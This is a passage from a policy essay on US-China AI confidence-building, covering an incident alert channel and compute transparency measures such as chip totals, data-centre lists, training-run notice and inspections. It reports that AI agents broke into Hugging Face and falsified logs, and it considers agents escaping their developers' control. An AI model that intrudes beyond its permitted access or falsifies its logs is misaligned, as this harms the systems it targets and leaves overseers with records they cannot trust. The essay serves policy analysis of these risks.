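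The generals, who think perceptions of intent must shift first, could point instead to warmer relations between Trump and Xi. The two had met twice by the end of September, and in Shenzhen Trump spoke of a "very special relationship" with Xi. Officials below them sounded less friendly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Less than two weeks after the meeting, three parts of the US government warned American firms that China's business environment had got much worse, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. As in Korea in 2018, relations seem to have improved most within the leaders' own circles.

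The governments' statements about each other's AI changed even less. In Geneva the Americans had complained of Chinese misuse and the Chinese of American restrictions. In November 2026 Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. On 1 December China's commerce ministry said American limits on chips and computing power were meant to suppress China's AI development, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. Two and a half years and an agreement after Geneva, each side was making nearly the same complaint it had made there. Public statements are a poor guide to what governments privately believe, but these give no sign that either government had come to see the other's intentions in AI as less hostile.

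Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has another explanation. He told AFP that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve these talks. This would be a shift in how Washington sees China's capability, the other half of threat perception. A government that feels safely ahead may think it has less to lose from talking. If Chan is right, American interest in the dialogue could fade if China caught up, even if relations were otherwise good. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and that this already complicates the talks.

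Fear of an accident best explains why the two governments chose an incident channel. The thaw probably made it easier to sign in September than it would have been in 2025, when they were raising tariffs on each other. The case is therefore about as ambiguous as the 1963 hotline. But it counts against the strongest form of the generals' claim, because the governments reached an agreement although their views of each other's intentions in AI had not visibly improved.

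### What the governments left open

A channel needs a contact at each end, a rule for when to use it and some understanding of what to say. The two governments have published none of these details. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has explained what happens after an alert.

The experts who spoke to VOA have suggestions:

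- Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks each side would need technical staff for the task, perhaps in an existing AI safety institution. Before that, each would have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents.
- On what should trigger an alert, Triolo suggests an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Chan would expect a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
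- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She would have word of anything that touched nuclear command systems reach both leaders quickly.

With Triolo's trigger, governments might exchange alerts often enough to get used to it, and a missed alert would stand out. The channel might go unused for years with Chan's trigger, and the officials who finally used it would be doing so for the first time.

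Triolo's point about reporting by companies matters because a government can't warn anyone about an incident it hasn't heard of. The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, China's government might have spent a week investigating an attack from America while the US government had no information to give it.

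It is harder to settle what an alert should disclose, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing detects American agents in its power grid and thinks an accident as likely as an attack. A government whose agents had escaped would send a message saying so nine times in ten, and an attacker would send the same message eight times in ten. After the message, the chance that it was an accident is

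0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The message has hardly helped. Seven in ten innocent governments would open the company's records, but only one in ten attackers would. If the American government also opened them, the chance that it was innocent would be 0.35 / 0.40, or about 88 per cent.

But those records would show how capable the agents are and which weakness they used to get in. In the terms used earlier, suppose a bare alert brings a gain (G) of 1 if the rival is peaceful, and a gain (B) and a loss (L) of 0.2 each if it is hostile. A state could agree to exchange bare alerts with almost any rival. If full disclosure raised L to 3, and raised B to 1 because the other side now has reason to believe the explanation, the state would need to be (3 − 1) / (3 − 1 + 1), or about 67 per cent, sure that its rival is peaceful. The records might also be unreliable, since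 the agents at Hugging Face falsified logs.

As a middle option, a state could name the systems its AI agents had entered and the hour at which it would shut the agents down. The other side could then check whether they stopped. This would reveal little about the model, and an attacker could do the same only by ending the attack. It would not work if the developer could no longer stop its agents, but the other government would urgently want to know that too.

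### The case for waiting

China has repeatedly closed or ignored its channels with the American armed forces when relations were bad. After Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks. These included meetings under a 1998 agreement meant to prevent accidents at sea and in the air, which resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request for a phone call with his Chinese counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

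This record counts against the view that shared danger is enough to keep such measures going. The maritime talks exposed China to very little and existed to prevent accidents that could hurt both sides, so on that view they should have survived. The American and Soviet navies held their annual review in May 1980, five months after the invasion of Afghanistan, whereas Beijing cancelled its equivalent over a visit that lasted less than a day. A hotline is not much use if one side won't answer it in a crisis, and an American government that had counted on it might be worse off than one that had made other plans.

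Chinese officials had a reason for treating these measures differently. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, said in effect that foreign ships and aircraft could best avoid incidents near China by staying away. On this view, safety rules make it easier for the US Navy to operate where China doesn't want it, so China loses from safer encounters. B is then negative, because China benefits from the risk. This reasoning applies less well to AI. China gains no obvious leverage from the risk that an American company's agents might accidentally get into a Chinese hospital's computers, so it has less reason to want that risk to persist.

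The risk that Beijing will use the dialogue as a bargaining chip applies more readily to the AI talks. Bessent and He Lifeng began them inside a trade negotiation, and the same officials are bargaining over tariffs under a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Either side could suspend the AI talks to put pressure on the other over another issue. By contrast, naval staffs worked out the terms of the Incidents at Sea Agreement away from political attention.

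Critics also worry that China could use talks to delay American measures it dislikes. The evidence so far is against this, since Washington tightened its chip rules in the week of the summit and Beijing objected but still received Trump. The more immediate danger may be that the dialogue is delayed. If the November round did not happen, the friction over chips would be an obvious explanation, though nobody outside the two governments could confirm it.

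### The case for starting

The record of suspended channels can also be read as a reason to start talks, since reopening a channel is usually easier than building a new one, particularly if the need arises suddenly. China and the United States signed the maritime agreement in 1998, and when they wanted to talk again in 2024, they had rules, regular participants and an agenda to return to. They have since met twice a year. During the week of the Shenzhen summit, officers from both sides met in Shanghai, reviewed how well their ships had followed the code for unplanned encounters at sea, and agreed on topics for 2027.

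None of the experts quoted here expects much from the dialogue, but none argues for waiting. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear, but that dialogue could still help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure. Triolo believes an incident channel could remain useful when tension is high, though he says its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chan considers a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Sisson says even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation, which is the officials' argument for a ladder of measures. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them.

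Bresnick's proposal is probably the easiest to defend because it reveals little. Comparing test methods, as Bessent wants, would reveal more. A government that explains how it checks a model for dangerous abilities also shows which abilities it looks for and which it may have missed. But much of this work is already public, and each country benefits if the other's developers catch a dangerous model before releasing it. Governments could start with published methods and hold back the rest until they had some experience dealing with each other.

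The case for starting is weaker for the military understanding. The governments have not defined a major operation and cannot check whether a human took part in one, and a hostile state would agree to the principle as readily as a peaceful one. By Kydd's reasoning about costly signals, neither government should infer much from the other's agreement. The understanding may still be useful as a starting point for defining terms. Officials can also work out how AI errors could start or escalate a war without first trusting each other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that concrete scenarios of this kind are still lacking, and he would like to see them developed before a disaster forces the work.

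Domestic preparation would also take time. The channel cannot work until both governments require their companies to report incidents quickly, and Washington has shown little interest in new rules. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A firm agreement with Beijing might give American officials a reason to require such reports, whereas waiting would leave both countries without prompt reports to share through the channel.

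### Trust before transparency, or after

Chinese and American officials have long disagreed about whether trust should come before practical exchanges. In a 2004 RAND study, Kevin Pollpeter described the Chinese military as working from the top down, with senior leaders having to agree on strategic questions and build trust before lower-ranking officers could share information. He described the American military as working from the bottom up, using practical exchanges to find areas of understanding.

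China's statements fit his description. Its 2010 defence white paper treats political trust as the basis for military confidence-building. When the foreign ministry suspended the arms control talks in 2024, its spokesman said that American arms sales had damaged the political atmosphere the talks required, and that Washington had to create the conditions for dialogue. In September 2026 another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, presented the AI dialogue as part of building a relationship of "strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University, said the presidents had reached a consensus and working teams should now put it into practice. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, called fear and suspicion a foolish way to approach AI, according to 吳's *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕*.

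The American texts put transparency first. The Pentagon's annual reports on China have argued that China's secrecy about its armed forces raises the risk of misunderstanding and miscalculation. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent similarly asked for alerts and shared test methods. He also warned against illusions, but he did not make better relations a condition for either measure.

Americans often see the Chinese position as an excuse for secrecy, while the Chinese tend to see the American one as a request for intelligence. Exposure explains much of the disagreement, even if neither side is acting in bad faith. A state with fewer weapons may rely on its rival not knowing how many it has or where they are, so it loses more than the stronger state if both open up. The weaker state therefore has a higher L and needs more trust before it will agree. The Soviet Union was in that position when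 it rejected open skies in 1955. China also argues that it has already been open about its intentions, because it has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Americans reply that they can't check a promise. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had much the same argument at Stockholm, where the East offered declarations and the West wanted inspections.

AI could reverse these roles. The United States has the lead, and VOA reports that Trump does not want to share it. If the channel required technical details of an escaped agent, American companies would probably have more to lose than Chinese ones, and Washington might be the government that wants trust to come first. China also says it wants more than a channel. A reporter suggested to Guo that the arrangement reflected the American approach, which concentrates on safety and warnings, more than China's, which includes ethical rules and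 multilateral cooperation. Guo answered that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

The two governments do not have to settle this argument to operate an incident channel, because alerting the other side to an incident requires little trust. But the Chinese view affects how long the channel will last. If Beijing regards the channel as a product of good relations, it is most likely to close the channel in a crisis, when each side would be quickest to mistake an accident for an attack. American negotiators could ask for a commitment that technical staff on both sides will keep answering even if ministers stop meeting. They would have a better chance of getting it if they moved the channel out of the trade talks, where either side can withhold it as leverage.

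## Whether transparency about compute should wait

An AI incident channel reports accidents after they happen. Some researchers want Washington and Beijing to go further and regularly tell each other about their compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends that rivals share the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on what their systems can do. This exchange would prepare for later verification and help each government judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophically dangerous. According to the paper, verification itself would require some minimum of trust, which puts its position on timing between those of the officials and the generals.

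Neither government has announced such an exchange. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says international proposals in this field are at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage". Whether the two governments should wait for better relations depends on what each measure would expose.

### Five measures, from national totals to technical checks

The least revealing step would be to publish a national total, such as the number of AI chips in the country. A rival would learn the scale of the effort but not where the chips were or what they were used for. Outsiders can already estimate much of what a total would reveal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and about 3.4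 million to other owners, some of them unknown.

A list of large data centres, with the power capacity of each, would also reveal their locations. A hostile rival could use it to choose targets for sabotage, computer attacks or missiles. The generals had the same fear about the list of army units. But satellites can already find the biggest sites. A data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres from above. It found every site in its sample over 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

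Smaller sites are much harder to find. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure is based on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. A government with good satellites could therefore work out for itself most of the locations on a list that stopped at 10 megawatts. The list would still save some work, since Epoch AI has so far located sites holding only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

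Advance notice of very large training runs would be more revealing. A training run is the weeks or months of calculation that produce a new model. If a state announced the date and size of a run, its rival would learn roughly when to expect a more capable system. The rival could then speed up its own work or time an attempt to steal the finished model. Satellites can't supply this information, because a building looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare go further than notice and would have an authority approve large runs beforehand.

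Visits would let a rival's experts count the chips, identify their makers and see how the owner had connected them. They would also see the guards, cabling and cooling plant, and could try to recruit staff. But they could see every rack without learning what the chips were calculating. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, usually alongside other checks.

Technical checks on the chips or their workloads are meant to supply what a visitor can't see. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three kinds:

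- Security features inside a chip could log what it does for confidential analysis.
- Devices attached to the cables could intercept the data that chips exchange, to check it against the work the owner declared.
- Sensors such as power meters could show how hard the chips were working, while analysts reran parts of the declared work on separate computers to see whether the results matched.

These checks would come close to an AI company's models, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. A state would also have to worry that the checking device contained a back door. Baker and colleagues think careful design could protect the secrets, but they expect that cheats could get round the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise finds that reliable versions of several of these tools do not yet exist. The methods available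 soonest are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, all of which rely on people. It is unclear how well they would work against a government that controlled who talked.

### A worked example: 100,000 chips

Take a hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio it would draw about 100 megawatts, so a satellite should find it easily. Suppose that the owner gets 40 per cent of the theoretical speed, and runs the site for 90 days. The total is

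100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

From this, a rival can work out that the site could perform no more than about 8 × 10^26 operations in that time, even at 100 per cent use, which a real training run would not reach.

Such a bound can be useful. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a fixed number of operations: one at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At 40 per cent use, the site would reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours, 10^25 in about three days and 10^27 in more than nine months. A rival worried about a model trained with 10^27 operations could conclude that this site would not produce one by spring.

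The bound does not show what the computing is for. The same 3 × 10^26 operations could train a chatbot or a model that finds weaknesses in power grids. They could also train a hundred smaller models, or go entirely to answering customers' questions. Even an accurate declaration of the number of chips, their speed and the site's power supply could leave all of these uses possible.

The bound also does not cover chips the owner has not declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult. A hidden site the same size as the declared one would double the total.

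The bound also loses value as methods improve. Suppose that every year developers halve the computation needed for a given result. After two years, the same site with the same chips could train a model in 90 days that would take more than 10^27 operations today. A limit written in operations would have to fall to keep up, and each reduction would extend it to smaller sites that satellites are less likely to find.

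### Why a data centre is harder to read than an exercise

In a military exercise, troops leave their barracks, gather somewhere, and go home. The Stockholm and Vienna rules depended on this, since other states had reason to ask why if troops stayed on after the closing date. A data centre, by contrast, runs all year for many customers, and its owner can switch chips from translating documents to planning cyberattacks by loading different software, without changing anything else about the site.

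A large training run is the nearest equivalent to a military exercise, because it has a beginning, an end and a size. But a developer can pause it or divide it among several sites. If states had to give notice of runs above a certain number of operations, someone would probably design runs to fall just below it, as Belarus and Russia appear to have done with troop numbers at Zapad-2017. Western governments could compare the announced figure with the troops they saw, but they would find it much harder to show that three training runs were parts of a single one.

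Troop notifications can also warn of an attack, since an army has to assemble before it invades. There is no good equivalent for compute. If a government suddenly took over capacity that companies had been renting to customers, outsiders might notice the shortage and wonder why. But a state that already had enough chips of its own could begin a dangerous project without any such sign.

### Coe and Vaynman's argument

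Arms races cost both sides money that an agreement could save, yet states rarely agree to limit weapons. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect its weapons, but that inspection also reveals other things. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better to use the information in a war or an arms race than to keep the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, there is no agreement.

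Their model shows when this happens. One state might arm secretly while the other watches. Let a be the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the next check, and d the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from the agreement, which the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. T is what the cheat gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the agreement can deter cheating if

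[a + d(1 − a)]S ≥ aT − k

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose because the watcher detects the effort or the new weapons reveal it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

With invented values of S = 10, T = 40 and k = 1, the required detection rate is at least 22 per cent if a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and about 63 per cent if it has a 20 per cent chance. If inspections good enough to detect more than half of all secret efforts would also show the watcher how to win a war, the two states can agree in the first case but not in the second.

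Coe and Vaynman's historical cases fit this well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, which governments could expand quickly from civilian factories and conscripts. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain feared they would reveal its low stocks of war material, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces even though it had ended its weapons programmes. Saddam feared that Washington would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow him, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

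Coe and Vaynman's theory challenges the generals' view. They argue that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary, so the danger of being watched has to fall before an agreement, and the rival's intent matters less. In their account of the 1987 missile treaty, negotiators dropped the American demand for inspections anywhere at any time and settled on access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. In the terms used earlier, L fell, though p may also have risen, since Gorbachev was coming to think a war with the West improbable.

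Coe and Vaynman's theory concerns verified limits, and a confidence-building measure sets no limit. A state that publishes its number of chips hasn't promised to own fewer, so it has little way to cheat except by misreporting the number. Only the theory's second requirement, that disclosure be safe for the state making it, applies in full. Transparency about compute is therefore easier to agree on than a cap, but also less valuable.

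### Counting chips and checking their use

Whether compute passes Coe and Vaynman's test depends on what a rival wants to know. Very large data centres resemble battleships in their size and long construction time, and their chips come from few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. A rival can therefore estimate the size of a state's largest sites without entering them, so declaring that size gives away little.

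The use of those chips is closer to the interwar aircraft factory. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Where the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, rivals need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but those inspections reveal too much other information. States almost never reached agreements on such technologies, including cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe expect the same for military AI.

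They contrast AI with nuclear power, where civilian and military uses also look alike but states have accepted inspections for decades. An inspector at a reactor learns about the state's nuclear programme and not much else. An inspector with full access to a commercial data centre could come across a bank's records, a drug company's research and an unreleased AI model. Governments can reduce this problem by keeping AI chips apart from other secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where verification would be much more difficult.

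In principle, engineers could build the equivalent of the missile sensor, a device that confirms that the chips did what the owner declared and reveals nothing else. Baker and colleagues are working towards this with their network taps and power sensors. A neutral inspectorate could also carry out inspections and report only whether a state had complied. But Coe and Vaynman warn that a state may doubt the inspectorate's neutrality or fear that its rival has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectorate in Iraq.

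Until such devices exist, Vaynman and Volpe advise governments to make agreements about conduct instead of capabilities. The AI incident channel fits that advice because it concerns what an AI system has done, not how it works, but a government can then respond only after the damage has occurred.

### Export controls and unequal exposure

American export controls mean that the ranking of measures from low exposure to high, treated so far as the same for both countries, is different for each. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and anything China discloses about its compute could help Washington enforce those restrictions.

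Even a national total could help the United States enforce or tighten its export controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials can account for a million advanced chips in China from legal sales and Chinese production. If Beijing then published a total of 1.4 million, the officials would know that 400,000 had been smuggled in or that Chinese factories were producing more than they had estimated. They would need more investigators to deal with smuggling, and might respond to higher production by tightening controls on chipmaking equipment. A visit would be worse still for China, because inspectors could read the makers' names and perhaps the serial numbers on the chips.

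American disclosure carries a different risk, because it could show Beijing how far ahead the United States is and in which direction its companies are moving. China might respond to a wide lead by spending more or trying harder to steal American models, and to a narrow one by racing. But the national compute total is among the safest things for Washington to publish, because company reports, building permits and satellite images already reveal much of it. Advance notice of a training run would do American companies more harm, since competitors at home and in China would learn when to expect a new model.

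The order of the measures on the ladder therefore differs for each country. For China, disclosing a total is already fairly risky, and giving notice of a single training run might be safer if the notice left out the kind of chip. In the generals' bet, suppose that each side gains 1 unit from exchanging totals with a peaceful rival, but that if the rival is hostile and uses the totals, China loses 3 units and the United States loses 0.5. China would have to be 75 per cent sure that American intentions were peaceful, while the United States would have to be about 33 per cent sure of China's. American officials might see a refusal as secrecy for its own sake, when China had refused because it had more to lose.

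Negotiators could reduce China's exposure by asking for less precise figures. If both states declared their compute in broad ranges, or gave the power capacity of large sites without the number or make of the chips, the gap between legal and actual supply would be harder to work out. Washington could promise not to use the data for enforcement, but China would have no way to check whether it kept the promise.

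Export controls could also give China something to gain from opening its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how foreign customers use their chips, governments might replace sweeping bans with narrower rules. American companies would then sell more chips, and harmless users could buy them. But the technical checks this requires are not ready yet. Beijing also complains that the controls are meant to hold back its development, so it may object to accepting inspections it considers illegitimate in exchange for access to chips.

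### Vienna Document practice for military AI

Some proposals cover military uses of AI but not compute. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, called a blanket ban on AI technologies unrealistic and recommended CBMs as a flexible way to set rules of conduct. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, turned to CBMs because talks on global rules were deadlocked. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief from a Canadian think tank, argues that the United States and China need CBMs to build trust, which is the officials' position.

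Miotto makes the most detailed proposal. He would borrow the parts of the Vienna Document that don't require anyone to inspect software:

- In their yearly exchange on defence planning, states would include spending on military AI, the AI-equipped weapons they plan to buy, and any new doctrine for using them. Senior officers would discuss the answers at the document's existing seminars.
- After an accident, such as an AI-piloted drone straying over a border, the state responsible would explain it through a named contact point. States would also keep a shared record of such incidents.
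- A state that introduced a major new type of AI-equipped weapon would demonstrate it to the others, as the Vienna Document already requires for new types of major weapons.

These measures sensibly avoid the problem of purpose. Miotto observes that if a neighbour sends AI-piloted drones to the border, a government may care less about how well the software works than about why the drones are there. The government can ask why they are there without inspecting the software.

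The demonstrations would probably build the least confidence. A state can show foreign officers an armoured vehicle that steers itself without revealing the algorithm, and a state that wanted to intimidate its neighbours would be glad to do so. Explanations after accidents are more promising, since both sides benefit if a lost drone doesn't start a fight.

On timing, Miotto seems to agree with both the generals and the officials. He writes that developing CSBMs depends on rebuilding trust, and he doesn't expect states to update the Vienna Document soon, but he wants them to adopt voluntary versions of these measures in the meantime. This is mostly because rivals accept some measures more readily than others. He cites research on CBMs for cyberspace which found that rivals are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises but may well exchange information on doctrine and on how they organise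 their cyber forces. Between 2013 and 2016 the OSCE's members adopted sixteen of these milder, voluntary measures by consensus, even though Russia annexed Crimea during those years. Russia and Ukraine therefore both agreed to them, but that doesn't show how fully either carried them out.

### Arguments for waiting

A compute figure that satellites can partly confirm would at least limit governments' guesses about each other, even though it would not show what the chips are for. Those who would wait can say that such figures will therefore reassure no one, because a suspicious government that learns of a new site with 100,000 chips will assume the worst use for them. This is probably true of the most suspicious officials. But governments already guess at each other's compute, and they tend to guess high when a rival is secretive. If a disclosed figure were higher than they expected, their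 alarm would be justified.

Disclosure is also hard to undo. A state can stop answering a hotline if relations get worse, but it can't make its rival forget where its data centres are. That is a good reason to start by disclosing what satellites already show, and to hold back smaller sites and technical details. But it is a weak reason to hold back everything, because chips age quickly and a hardware list soon loses much of its military and commercial value, even if the buildings stay where they are.

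A third reason to wait is that the politics may change. In a 2026 book, Jane Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by making a rival's future conduct uncertain. States that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Gorbachev's rise seems to fit this pattern. If she is right, the generals should be waiting for uncertainty about the rival, which may come well before they think better of it. But nobody can predict when such upheaval will happen, and a government could use the opportunity only if it had a proposal ready.

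### Arguments for starting

The best argument for starting is that the technical work will take years. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures, network taps, tests for falsified data, and small computing clusters that both sides can guard. The generals can answer that each country is free to fund this research at home and tell its rival nothing, and they are right about much of it. But neither side would install a device it suspected of spying, so engineers from both would eventually have to examine the design together. They would expose little if they began with the sensor and left out the AI models.

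Each year of delay also adds untracked chips that governments would have to find later. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends that governments start tracking chips now and require large providers to report the location of their data centres to domestic regulators. Rivals don't have to see the reports, so governments can take these steps without trusting each other's intentions. The main risk is that a single government file listing every site would be an attractive target for spies.

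Officials who see value in regular practice would add that a modest yearly exchange of compute data teaches both sides how to run one. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as an AI chip, whether to count chips still in boxes, and how to treat a site that a foreign company rents. Two decades of exchanges under the Vienna Document did not restrain Moscow, which is a reason not to expect too much. But those exchanges did produce working definitions, and such definitions would be just as useful to governments that still distrusted each other.

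Washington could publish a yearly national compute total without an agreement and invite Beijing to do the same, much as Osgood advised. By Kydd's reasoning, Beijing would learn little about American intent from this, because a hostile United States could publish the same figure while giving up little, and might want to show off its lead. China's silence would be equally weak evidence of its intent, since publishing its own total could harm it. The better reason for Washington to publish is that doing so would show other governments what a declaration looks like and reveal little that Epoch AI has not already estimated.

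### The three positions, measure by measure

The table applies the three positions to each measure between the United States and China.

| Measure | Perceptions must shift first | Measures can create the shift | Shared danger is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | No for the United States; probably yes for China, unless in broad bands | Slightly, since a hostile state could publish too | Barely relevant, as totals prevent few accidents |
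| List of sites above 10 megawatts | Only a little, if it omits the make of the chips | Slightly, if satellites confirm the list every year | Partly, if each side fears overestimating the other |
| Notice of very large training runs | Yes, if notice includes date, size and purpose | Yes, if runs match the notices over several years | Perhaps, if both fear a dangerous run |
| Visits | Yes, especially for China while export controls last | Yes, because a hostile state would be reluctant to admit visitors | No, because the exposure is too high |
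| Technical checks on chips or workloads | Yes, until devices can protect secrets | Yes, but only once the checks are reliable | Enough for joint research, not for use |
| Defence-planning exchange on military AI | Little, if states choose what to include | Slightly, through repeated discussion | Partly, if it prevents misreading of new weapons |
| Explanations after military AI accidents | No | Slightly, through prompt and accurate answers | Yes |

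Notice of training runs is the hardest row to settle. The generals can object that a rival would learn from the notices, and that a run is easy to split to avoid giving notice. The officials can reply that a record of accurate notices would be better evidence of good faith than any published total. Shared danger would settle this only if both governments came to believe that a single run could produce a system its own developer might lose control of. Each would then want to know about the other's largest runs for its own safety, and might accept some exposure in return.

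Governments could begin with a narrower form of notice. After a company completed a training run above 10^26 operations, its government could announce the run, give its size as a range, and say whether the model had been tested for dangerous abilities before release. The notice would come too late for a rival to interfere with the run, and would contain too little detail to help the rival copy it. The rival would have to take the reported size and testing largely on trust, so the notice would do little to reassure a suspicious government. But if an unannounced model of that size later appeared on the market, the omission would be obvious, and the other government could ask about it.
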